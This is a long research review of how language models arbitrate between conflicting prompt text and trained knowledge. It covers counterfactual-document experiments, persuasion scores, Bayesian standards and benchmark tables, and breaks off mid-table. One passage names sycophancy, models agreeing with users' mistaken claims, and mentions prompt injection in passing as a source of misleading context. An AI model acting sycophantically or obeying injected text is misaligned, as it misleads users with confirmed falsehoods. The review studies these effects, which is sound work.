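# Conflicts between in-context information and parametric knowledge in language models

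## Two places an answer can come from: the weights and the context

A large language model can draw an answer from two places. One is its weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes. Training stores a great deal of information in them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The other is the context, which is all the text in the model's input for the current answer, including instructions, documents, examples and earlier turns of the conversation. Usually the two agree, or only one is relevant to the question. A context-memory conflict occurs when they support different answers. Researchers study which source prevails under which conditions, what happens inside the network when it does, and how training produces the balance between them.

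One such conflict followed the United States' strike on Venezuela early on January 3, 2026. The United States announced that it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him abroad, Fortune (2026) reported. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several AI products about the raid. ChatGPT's reply included the words "That didn't happen" and stated that the United States had not invaded Venezuela, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (CJR, 2026). *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the AI critic Marcus, quotes more of the report by Wired's executive editor, Brian Barrett. ChatGPT attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, and the search product Perplexity rejected the premise of the question. Claude and Google's system did not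 make the mistake.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so none of its training text could have described the raid, and its weights supported the answer that Maduro was in office. The only contrary evidence in the context was the wording of the user's question, which is weak evidence because people also ask about events that never happened. Two days later, the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. CJR argues that the model is unlikely to have been retrained within two days, so stale training data cannot be the whole explanation. The product had also been inconsistent about when to run a search. Marcus got correct answers within a couple of hours and supposed that OpenAI had patched the problem, though an outsider could hardly tell a patch from a search that happened to run. The answer probably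 changed because the context had changed, while the weights stayed the same.

### What training puts in the weights

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the text "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller values to other words. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An assistant writes everything by repeating these steps. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the model computes P(next token | context).

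The probabilities depend on the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, most of them weights. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the token that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This process puts facts into the weights without anyone entering them one by one, because a model cannot reliably complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" unless its weights favor Virginia Woolf, and the same goes for sentences about the capital of Poland.

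A model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that was told to translate "The small dog" into French and returned an English sentence in which the dog crossed the road. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which people or other models preferred one, and then on problems whose answers a program can check. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, and it teaches the model not only facts but also habits, such as refusing certain requests or answering in a certain format. Such a habit is a trained disposition, a tendency to answer or act in a certain way unless the context changes it. The context can contradict a trained disposition just as it can contradict a fact.

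Using the model does not change its weights, so the information in a prompt affects only that conversation. Researchers speak of in-context learning when a model solves a task from examples or facts in the prompt, and of in-weights learning when it relies on associations stored during training. The context window, the stretch of tokens that the model can take into account at once, now runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. It can hold a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text), the user's question, any documents fetched by the surrounding software, and the part of the answer generated so far. The network receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, with markers that separate the operator's text from the user's but nothing that marks a sentence as true or false.

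### Knowledge that need not be true

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes parametric knowledge as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. In practice, it means whatever the model can produce without supporting text in the prompt, and it is often called "memory". The word "knowledge" is misleading because the definition does not require truth. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's men being football world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained before that match still produces Argentina, while one sentence about the final in the prompt supplies the correction.

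Training text can also be wrong from the start. One published preference dataset, from which Jurafsky and Martin print examples, contains the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie. The response marked as better includes the claim that in the United States all processed foods sold in bottles are called smoothies. Training on such a pair pushes the weights slightly toward a falsehood.

The weights may also hold no answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked models who wrote certain books, with no misleading text in the prompt, the smaller models, including those of the Pythia family up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the authors. If such a model then repeats a false author from the prompt, it has not overridden a stored answer. Text that contradicts the facts therefore creates a context-memory conflict only if it also contradicts what that particular model would otherwise have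 answered.

### "The capital of Poland is London"

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this conflict with the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They filled the same template with other countries and wrong capitals, 62,992 combinations in all, and ran the prompts on Pythia and GPT-2, two families of small models with public weights.

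Warsaw is the memory answer, which the model gives when the false statement is absent, and London is the context answer, which the prompt supports. Comparing P(London | statement, question) with P(Warsaw | statement, question) shows which source prevails. Neither probability is normally zero, so the margin can be wide or narrow. Whatever process in the model leads to one city or the other is usually called arbitration.

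The model may also name neither city. Yu and colleagues had each model write a sentence and checked which of the two cities appeared in it. One or the other appeared at least 80 percent of the time, depending on the size of the model, so up to a fifth of outputs may have contained neither. Those outputs might name a third city or fail to answer the question. An output can also contain both names, for example if it explains that the prompt gives London but the capital is Warsaw.

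It isn't obvious what the model should answer, because the prompt could contain a mistake or could be setting up a make-believe world in which the next question is set. Yu and colleagues say that the added statement makes the task ambiguous, and they treat the answer as evidence of which reading the model tends to follow.

### Two parts of the network

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of their textbook. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After the last block, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

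A block has two main parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. For the token at position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for that token and every earlier one, at position j, a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. It then compares the query with each key:

αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, which is multiplied by one more matrix and added to the residual stream at position i. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight its value vector gets. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head's output at "it" may come mostly from "chicken" and "road".

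The other part is the feed-forward layer. It takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The same weights apply at every position, and nothing from any other position enters the calculation.

In the Poland prompt, London appears near the beginning, and the model predicts its answer at the end. Only attention can carry London to that position. Warsaw isn't in the prompt, so the weights have to supply it. Researchers have often linked such stored facts to the feed-forward layers, and Yu and colleagues cite several of these studies. They also cite work in which attention heads extract a fact from the position of its subject, here "Poland". Some attention heads may therefore copy London forward while others retrieve Warsaw.

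Exactly where a model stores a fact is not fully settled. Augenstein reports an experiment in which her group could remove most of a model's feed-forward neurons without changing its predictions much. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that those neurons hold most of the model's knowledge. Her group guesses that attention weights encode part of it.

### Conflicts between documents and conflicts within memory

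The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi et al., 2024) distinguishes context-memory conflict from two other kinds. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the context contradict each other, as when a search returns one page that gives Warsaw as a country's capital and another that gives London. In an intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers to the same question when it is phrased differently, even with no contradictory text in the context. Xu and colleagues trace this mainly to inconsistencies in the pretraining data.

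The distinction affects what people can do about a conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that adding context, such as a better document or a clearer instruction, gives some control over a context-memory conflict. Such a conflict also involves mechanisms that depend on earlier text, such as induction heads, which are attention heads that find a previous occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it.

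The word "memory" can mislead when applied to AI agents. Many agents store facts about the user outside the model, and the software inserts entries from this "memory" into the prompt. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines clashes between such a memory and an agent's stored procedures. It classes them as inter-context conflicts because, when the model runs, both are text in its input.

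Real cases can combine these kinds of conflict. Suppose a search on the evening of January 3 had returned a December profile of President Maduro along with the first reports of the raid. The documents would have contradicted each other, and the information in ChatGPT's weights would have matched the older one.

### Why neither source should always win

The survey by Xu and colleagues identifies two main causes of context-memory conflict, which call for opposite remedies. The first is that the world changes after training ends. Developers can edit individual facts in the weights, but this may leave the model inconsistent elsewhere. They can also keep training the model on new text, but this is expensive and can erase older knowledge. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and places them in the context, avoids these problems. But it makes conflicts inevitable,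 because the outdated fact is still in the weights. A model that always answered from its weights would gain nothing from the fetched documents.

The other cause is misinformation. People plant false pages where a search will find them, and they hide instructions in documents that an assistant is likely to process, which is called prompt injection. Users can also be wrong, and models have a documented tendency to agree with them, called sycophancy. A model that always followed its context would have confirmed Maduro's capture to Wired based only on the question, and would have done the same a month earlier, before the capture had happened.

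How much weight a model should give the context depends partly on the kind of fact. Augenstein and her group sort facts into static ones, which have a single correct version, temporal ones, which change over time, and disputable ones, which depend on the point of view. A recent document should count for a lot on who governs a country but very little on who wrote a nineteenth-century novel. The purpose of the question also matters. If a reading test describes an invented Europe in which London is the capital of Poland, London is the correct answer. The context-following rate, the share of conflict cases in which a model gives the context answer, therefore measures a model's behavior rather than its accuracy.

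## Counterfactual documents: how a conflict is built and scored

To measure how often a model follows its context, researchers need to know in advance both the answer the model gives from memory and the answer the context supports. They usually start with a closed-book test, in which they ask the model the question without a document, record its memory answer and check that this answer is stable. Then they write or edit a text to support a different answer, the context answer. They ask the question again with this counterfactual document in the prompt, and classify the reply as the context answer, the memory answer or neither. A mistake at any step can change the context-following rate a lot, and two well-known studies that handled the steps differently reached nearly opposite conclusions.

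### What the model answers on its own

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on two sets of questions. PopQA has 14,267 questions about people, places and works, and StrategyQA has 2,290 true-or-false questions that require multi-step reasoning. Each model had to give an answer and a paragraph of supporting background. On PopQA, GPT-4 was right 50.8 percent of the time and Llama2-7B 24.1 percent. Xie and colleagues kept the wrong answers but dropped "Unknown" replies, which made up 11 percent of ChatGPT's replies.

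Including questions that the model cannot answer correctly without a document inflates the context-following rate. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions correctly on its own. When given false documents, it repeats the document's answer for 20 of those 40 questions and for all of the other 60. The context-following rate is 80 percent across all 100 questions, but only 50 percent across the 40 where the document contradicts an answer the model had stored.

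A single closed-book answer may also be a guess. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore ask the model each question in several wordings and keep the question only if the model takes the same side every time and rejects the alternative. One yes-or-no question would not be enough, because the model may be sycophantic and agree with whatever the question suggests. Sun and colleagues think their filter reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

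As another check, Xie and colleagues gave each model its own background paragraph as evidence and asked the question again. Although nothing in the prompt contradicted the first answer, the share of PopQA answers that changed ranged from 2.3 percent for Llama2-70B to 16.6 percent for Vicuna-33B. The researchers discarded these questions, so their results describe only stable answers, and the set of questions differs between models. After all the filters, 9,544 PopQA questions remained for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B.

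### Replacing one name with another

The easiest way to make a counterfactual document is entity substitution, which replaces the answer's name in a real passage with another name. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Given a question q, an answer a and a passage c that contains a, their program puts a new name a′ wherever it finds a in the passage, which produces a passage c′ that supports a′. For example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 becomes one about it declaring war on Taiwan. The method only works when the answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, because name-recognition software has to find it.

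Longpre and colleagues used four kinds of substitution, which they illustrate with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates.

| Substitution | Where the new name comes from | Replacement for Saint Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type | The United Nations |
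| Popularity | An entity of the same type with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | John Wayne |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter |

The researchers graded samples by hand. After a corpus substitution, the new name fitted the grammar in 84 percent of passages, compared with 98 percent for the originals. After a type swap, which they meant to be absurd, it fitted in 16 percent.

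Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that the software also misses some mentions of the old answer. If one sentence of the altered passage still names Germany, a model that answers "Germany" may have read it there. In that case, the experimenter would wrongly count the answer as coming from memory.

### What swapped names did to T5

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a model that writes its answer word by word, in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with one retrieved passage per question. At test time they gave it the correct passage, either intact or altered. They did no closed-book test. Instead, they counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the intact passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

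M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. In the terms used so far, M_R is the number of memory answers divided by the total number of memory and context answers.

With corpus substitutions, M_R was 29.5 percent on questions from the training set, 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5 percent on questions whose answers had not. On questions from NewsQA, a set based on news articles, it was 9.3 percent. A T5 model fine-tuned on NewsQA instead gave the original answer up to 75 percent of the time.

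Longpre and colleagues concluded that such models rely too much on memory. Their results support this for questions close to the fine-tuning data. The low ratios on other questions are harder to interpret, because a model can answer correctly by reading the intact passage without having known the fact beforehand. T5 may have had no answer in memory for many of the unfamiliar questions. On familiar questions, M_R rose from under 15 percent in the smallest model to at least 50 percent in the largest, but some of that rise may also be due to the larger models having more answers to recall.

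M_R also depended on training and on the replacement. T5 gave more answers from memory when the passages in its fine-tuning data had often lacked the answer, presumably because it had learned to answer without them. Adding altered passages to the fine-tuning data reduced M_R on training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. It also raised accuracy on intact passages from 32.9 to 40.0 percent for questions with unfamiliar answers. Absurd replacements had the largest effect. On familiar questions, T5 kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time when a name or other text replaced a date or number.

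### Replies that match neither answer

M_R leaves out every reply that gives neither answer, and T5 produced many of them. Suppose a model gives the original answer 20 percent of the time, the substitute 50 percent, and something else 30 percent, which is roughly what happened on the familiar questions. M_R is then 0.2/0.7, or 29 percent. The remaining 71 percent is the substitute's share of the replies that gave one of the two answers, while the model followed the context in 50 percent of all replies.

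Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other replies to corpus substitutions. Almost half were made up. Given an altered passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", for example, the model answered "the oiled bird". Another fifth were variants of one of the two answers, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and were marked wrong only because the scoring required an exact match. Alias substitution is a useful control because it creates no factual conflict (Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same person), yet the model still gave some other answer at least 15 percent of the time. Editing a passage can therefore change a model's answer even if the edit contradicts nothing.

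Researchers can avoid unclear replies by offering a fixed set of options. Xie and colleagues let the model choose between the memory answer, the context answer and "Uncertain". They also report M_R, which excludes uncertain replies. This exclusion makes little difference on PopQA, but on StrategyQA PaLM2 chose "Uncertain" 41.8 percent of the time when given one passage supporting each answer. Its M_R of 55.3 percent therefore corresponds to about 32 percent memory answers and 26 percent context answers among all replies. Listing the options also puts the memory answer in the prompt.

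Another option is to have a second model grade free-text replies. Sun and colleagues switched from this to multiple choice because they found that conflicts between the text and the grader's parametric knowledge caused grading errors.

Refusals also complicate scoring, because adding a document can change how often a model refuses. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked models to take sides on contentious issues. With no arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to answer on gun control 83.3 percent of the time. Adding arguments sharply reduced refusals, even when the two sides were balanced. An experimenter who discards refusals would therefore be comparing different groups of cases before and after adding the arguments.

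### Writing the evidence from scratch

Xie and colleagues suspected that models resisted swapped names because the resulting passages made little sense, so they had ChatGPT write new passages. If a model had answered that Demis Hassabis was the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the researchers might choose Jeff Dean as the counter-answer and ask ChatGPT for text supporting it. One of the generated passages states that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites a government website, and describes the royal palace there. The researchers then used a separate model to check that each passage supported its answer, and discarded those that did not. In a hand check of 200 examples, the checking model was right 99 percent of the time.

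When generated passages were the only evidence, most models usually gave the context answer. The first column of the table shows M_R on PopQA with two passages contradicting the model's memory answer and none supporting it. The other columns show M_R as the share of supporting passages grew.

| Model | M_R (%), 0 of 2 passages support memory | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 86.2 |
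| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 91.0 |
| PaLM2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3 | 32.5 | 52.3 | 80.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 72.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7 | 29.5 | 45.9 | 74.6 |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 87.7 |

The results on StrategyQA were less uniform. With two opposing passages and no supporting one, M_R ranged from 2.6 percent for ChatGPT to 44.9 percent for Vicuna-7B.

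Xie and colleagues conclude that models are highly receptive to a single source but show a strong "confirmation bias" when they see both sides. The jump from the first column to the third does not establish that bias, because any reader who had seen only one side would move toward the middle after seeing the other. Showing the bias would require a ratio clearly above 50 percent. On PopQA the ratio ranged from 43.0 to 65.4 percent, with ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B below half.

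The columns for three passages allow a better test. If only the number of passages mattered, a model's ratios for one in three and two in three would add up to 100. They add up to 141 for GPT-4 and 137 for Vicuna-33B, which suggests a clear preference for memory. The total is 116 for ChatGPT and below 100 for PaLM2 and Llama2-70B. Some of the passages came from Wikipedia rather than ChatGPT, so the two sides may not have been equally convincing.

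The clearest evidence that ChatGPT favors its memory answers comes from an experiment in which Xie and colleagues cut the evidence for one side down to a bare statement of its answer. Shortening the counterevidence reduced ChatGPT's context answers from 56.7 to 18.8 percent. Shortening the evidence for memory barely changed its memory answers, which went from 42.7 to 43.9 percent.

Passage order mattered more than memory for some models. Llama2-7B's M_R on PopQA was 33.3 percent when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 percent when it came second. PaLM2 also favored the later passage, while ChatGPT slightly favored the earlier one. Order hardly affected GPT-4. If the evidence had always appeared in the same order, Llama2-7B could have seemed to strongly prefer either source, depending on the order used.

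### Does fluency explain the disagreement?

Xie and colleagues say their single-source result contradicts Longpre and colleagues' conclusion, and attribute the difference to coherence. They also tested their own models on passages with swapped names. One passage claimed that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." With swapped names, the models often kept their answers from memory, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. With generated text, they mostly switched to the passage's answer. The models and the scoring were the same in both conditions, so the gap shows that how researchers write the contradiction affects the result.

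It is less clear that fluency causes the difference. According to Goyal and colleagues, most of the generated passages put the answer near the beginning, where it may be easy to find. The passages also state the answer plainly, because the checking model had to confirm that they supported it. The swapped passages used a random entity of the same type as the new name, whereas the generated ones supported an answer that had the same relation to another subject, such as another country's capital. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a coherent passage increased context answers in all 31 models they tested, but that unrelated prose also did so in the larger Pythia models. To isolate coherence, an experimenter would have to keep the false answer, its position and the passage length the same, and change only whether the surrounding details fit.

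The disagreement between the two studies is also smaller than their conclusions suggest. T5 had an M_R of 1.5 percent on questions with unfamiliar answers, lower than ChatGPT's 3.7 percent with generated evidence. The high ratios in the earlier study came from questions whose answers T5 had seen during fine-tuning, whereas Xie and colleagues tested general-purpose models without training them on the questions.

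Filtering complicates the comparison further. Xie and colleagues removed unstable memory answers, which should have made the remaining ones harder to change. They also removed passages that did not clearly support the false answer, which should have made the evidence more effective. These effects oppose each other, and the published numbers don't show how large either was.

The instructions probably also contributed. Xie and colleagues told the models to answer from the evidence. When they gave ChatGPT only an irrelevant passage, it gave its memory answer 9.8 percent of the time and chose "Uncertain" 72 percent of the time. That passage didn't contradict the memory answer, so ChatGPT seems to have withheld it because of the instructions. The instructions may also explain some of the context answers to false passages. Coherence plausibly contributes too, but these experiments don't show how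 much.

### Measuring shifts in probability

All of these scores count answers. A count changes only when a different answer comes out on top, so it can miss a large change in the probabilities underneath. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the probabilities directly. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

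ψ(c, q) = Σₐ P(a | c, q) · ln [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. P(a | q) is the baseline probability of an answer, averaged over the contexts that might precede the question, and P(a | c, q) is its probability after this context. The formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the context doesn't change the probabilities, and it is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

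Suppose the only possible answers are Warsaw and London. The baseline probabilities are 0.9 for Warsaw and 0.1 for London. After the statement that the capital of Poland is London, they become 0.6 and 0.4. The persuasion score is

ψ = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31 nats

The model's top answer is still Warsaw, so a count would show no effect even though the probability of London has quadrupled. Conversely, if a context moves Warsaw from 0.51 to 0.49 and London from 0.49 to 0.51, the top answer changes but the persuasion score is only about 0.0008 nats. This would count as a full success for the context, although the model had almost no preference to begin with.

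The two approaches differ less when the probabilities are extreme. Xie and colleagues sampled 1,000 cases in which Llama2-7B chose the context answer over its memory. In 91.3 percent of them, the model gave that answer a probability of at least 95 percent.

Du and colleagues' second score describes the question rather than a single context. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over the contexts that might precede the question, weighted by how likely each one is:

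χ(q) = Σ_c P(c) · ψ(c, q)

Suppose the false statement about London is one of four equally likely contexts, and the model is certain of Warsaw after each of the other three. The average probability of London is then 0.1, which matches the baseline. The other three contexts each have a persuasion score of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, so the susceptibility score is (0.311 + 3 × 0.105)/4, or about 0.16 nats. This is also the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer on average.

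Du and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia models with 122 types of question, such as a country's official language. For Pythia-6.9B, they compared contexts that led the model to give the context's answer with contexts that did not. The successful contexts had significantly higher persuasion scores for 59 percent of question types when the questions were open, but for only 34 percent when they were yes-or-no. Questions with a high M_R rarely had high susceptibility, but those with a low M_R could have almost any susceptibility. The probability scores are therefore related to the counts but not equivalent to them.

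The persuasion score does not show which answer a context favors. If Warsaw and London start at 0.5 each, a context that raises Warsaw to 0.9 gets the same score, 0.37 nats, as one that raises London to 0.9. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* with a targeted score. The experimenter names a target answer, and the simplest version of the score is the change in that answer's probability, P(target | c, q) − P(target | q). In the first Warsaw example, the score for London is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and a context that made London less likely would get a negative score. A fuller version gives partial credit for nearby answers, such as a film rating of 4 when the target is 5.

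Nguyen and colleagues also found that contradictory information inserted into a longer context shifted the probabilities more when it was at the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. The top answers did not show this pattern.

Probability scores also have practical limits. Working out the probability of every possible answer takes too much computation, so Du and colleagues used only the first token after the question. This fails when the two answers start with the same token. If the memory answer were New Delhi and the context answer New York, the probability of "New" would not distinguish between them.

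## How firmly the model holds the fact, and how far it should yield

The persuasion score measures how far a context moves a model's probabilities, but not how far it should move them. For a reader who only wants the truth, Bayes' rule gives the correct shift. The reader multiplies the probability each answer had beforehand (the prior) by the chance that the source would have said what it said if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

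### What a rational reader would do

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model's memory gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. A source that is right 80 percent of the time says B. If B is true, the source says so with probability 0.8. If A is true, the source says B only by mistake, with probability 0.2. Therefore

P(B | source says B) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

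The probability of B has tripled, but A is still the better answer. If memory had given A only 0.6, the same source would have raised B to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and the model should have switched to B. In this two-answer case, the model should follow the source when the source's reliability exceeds the prior for A.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and then it also matters which mistakes the source tends to make. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the rule for this case. A source that says B should shift the log-odds of B against A by

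ln [r / (1 − r)] − ln ν(B | A)

Here r is the source's reliability, and ν(B | A) is the share of its mistakes that name B when the truth is A. With only two answers, every mistake names B, so ν is 1 and the second term vanishes. If there are 100 wrong answers and the source picks among them at random when it is wrong, ν is 0.01. If the model's memory still gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, the probability of B should rise to about 0.98, because a random mistake would rarely name the model's second choice. A web page that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is much weaker evidence, since people who get that capital wrong often name Sydney.

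Applying this standard requires information about how reliable the source is on this kind of question and what mistakes it tends to make. The model's probabilities must also be calibrated, so that answers it holds at 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. It must be clear whether the source is independent of the training text, because a page the model was trained on adds little when a search returns it again. Facts that change also require the document's date. Finally, it must be clear that the user wants the truth, since the standard doesn't apply to a request to report what a document says. A prompt rarely supplies all of this.

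Kawada and Kellis measured how much of its prior a model carries over, which is a part of the rule that doesn't depend on the source. They recorded how likely a model was to give each answer to a problem such as 4 × 28 + 15, then told it that a calculator had returned 137 (the correct answer is 127). In their formula, the final log-odds equal the prior log-odds times a weight, plus a term for the evidence. A rational reader has a weight of 1. On arithmetic, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, and the weights were higher when the number came from a user than when it came from a tool.

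In the first example above, a weight of 0.4 on the prior would put B at 0.62 instead of 0.31, which is enough to change the answer. With a prior of 0.6 for A, it would put B at 0.77 instead of 0.73, a small difference. A low weight on the prior therefore distorts the result most when the model is most confident. But a model can underweight both its prior and the evidence, so a low weight on the prior doesn't prove that it defers too much overall. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every model tested changed its probabilities by less than Bayes' rule required, although larger models came closer.

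*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a similar threshold, under which a strong belief should give way only to a source with stronger expected support. In its experiments, tools helped models whose initial belief in the correct answer was weak and, as the standard predicts, harmed those whose belief was strong.

### Confidence and the size of the error

A model can hold a fact "firmly" in three senses that researchers often merge. It may give its answer a high probability, its training text may have mentioned the fact often, or the fact may be one that never changes. Bayes' rule deals only with the first sense, confidence.

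Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested how far the leading models of that time yield to a source text. They had GPT-4o write more than 1,200 questions from drug information pages, news reports, Olympic records and Wikipedia articles. Each model answered first without the source text and then with it. In most versions of the text, they had changed the answer by a controlled amount. Numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much, and years moved by up to a century. Names changed slightly, significantly or comically (Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface). The researchers also included the unaltered texts, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every text.

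| Model | Memory right, document wrong: memory answer (%) | Document's answer (%) | Neither (%) | Document right, memory wrong: document's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

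Wrong documents overrode right answers in 31 to 63 percent of cases. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but Opus accepted wrong ones only about half as often. Opus was therefore better at telling correct documents from wrong ones, and a general tendency to reject documents can't explain the difference.

For the three models whose token probabilities are available, Wu and colleagues compared the probability of the closed-book answer with how often the model later preferred the document. For every 10-point increase in confidence, the model chose the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. This relationship is weak compared with how a rational reader who knew the document's reliability would behave. Such a reader would follow the document whenever their own confidence was below that reliability, and otherwise keep their own answer. Uncertainty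 about the reliability would make the switch more gradual, but even the steepest of the measured slopes amounts to a drop of only 45 points between no confidence and complete confidence.

Some of this flatness may be sensible, because the models were overconfident in their closed-book answers. Llama-3 gave these answers an average probability of 0.73, but only 23 percent of them were right. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.68 and 47 percent. The probabilities still contained information that the models didn't use. Wu and colleagues ranked each closed-book answer's probability among those of the other closed-book answers, and did the same for the answers given with a document. When the closed-book answer ranked higher, they used it instead of the answer given with the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, although the model also kept its own wrong answers somewhat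 more often.

The size of the error mattered too. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, was 20 mg, while the reference page gave 30. The model accepted 45 mg from an altered page but kept to 20 when the page gave 3, 12 or 300. In Bayesian terms, a larger error means a lower prior for B. The model already gave some probability to a slightly wrong value, but an absurd one starts with a prior near zero.

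The override rates depend on the test. In their standard prompt, Wu and colleagues told the models to use the retrieved text. With a looser prompt that let GPT-4 use its own judgment, it gave the document's answer less often, and that rate fell faster as confidence rose. The test also included far more wrong documents than a normal search would return. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in documents from real searches. A model that defers at a rate suited to ordinary search results will therefore defer too often on a test like this one.

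*When to Trust Context* (2025) found the same pattern in six models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Models adopted the altered value more often when they didn't know the fact or were unsure of it than when they knew it well. The paper estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often its answers agreed.

### Model size, frequency and missing knowledge

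Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether larger models, which know more facts, also resist false statements more. They used 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on capitals, using 47,299 prompts about 218 countries, and added five other kinds of fact with 193 to 532 prompts each. Each model wrote up to ten tokens, and the researchers checked whether the reply contained the answer from memory or the one from the context. Replies with neither answer counted for neither side. The researchers also compared the probabilities of the two answers, which forces a choice. The two methods agreed closely on memory answers (a correlation of 0.98) but less well on context answers (0.73), mainly because the written replies sometimes gave a third answer.

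The table shows the average share of memory answers, its rank correlation with model size, and how post-training changed the share.

| Kind of fact | Memory answers (%) | Correlation with size | Qwen3 post-training (points) | Ministral-3 Instruct (points) | Ministral-3 Reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 30 | 0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athlete's sport | 22 | 0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
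| Book's author | 18 | 0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
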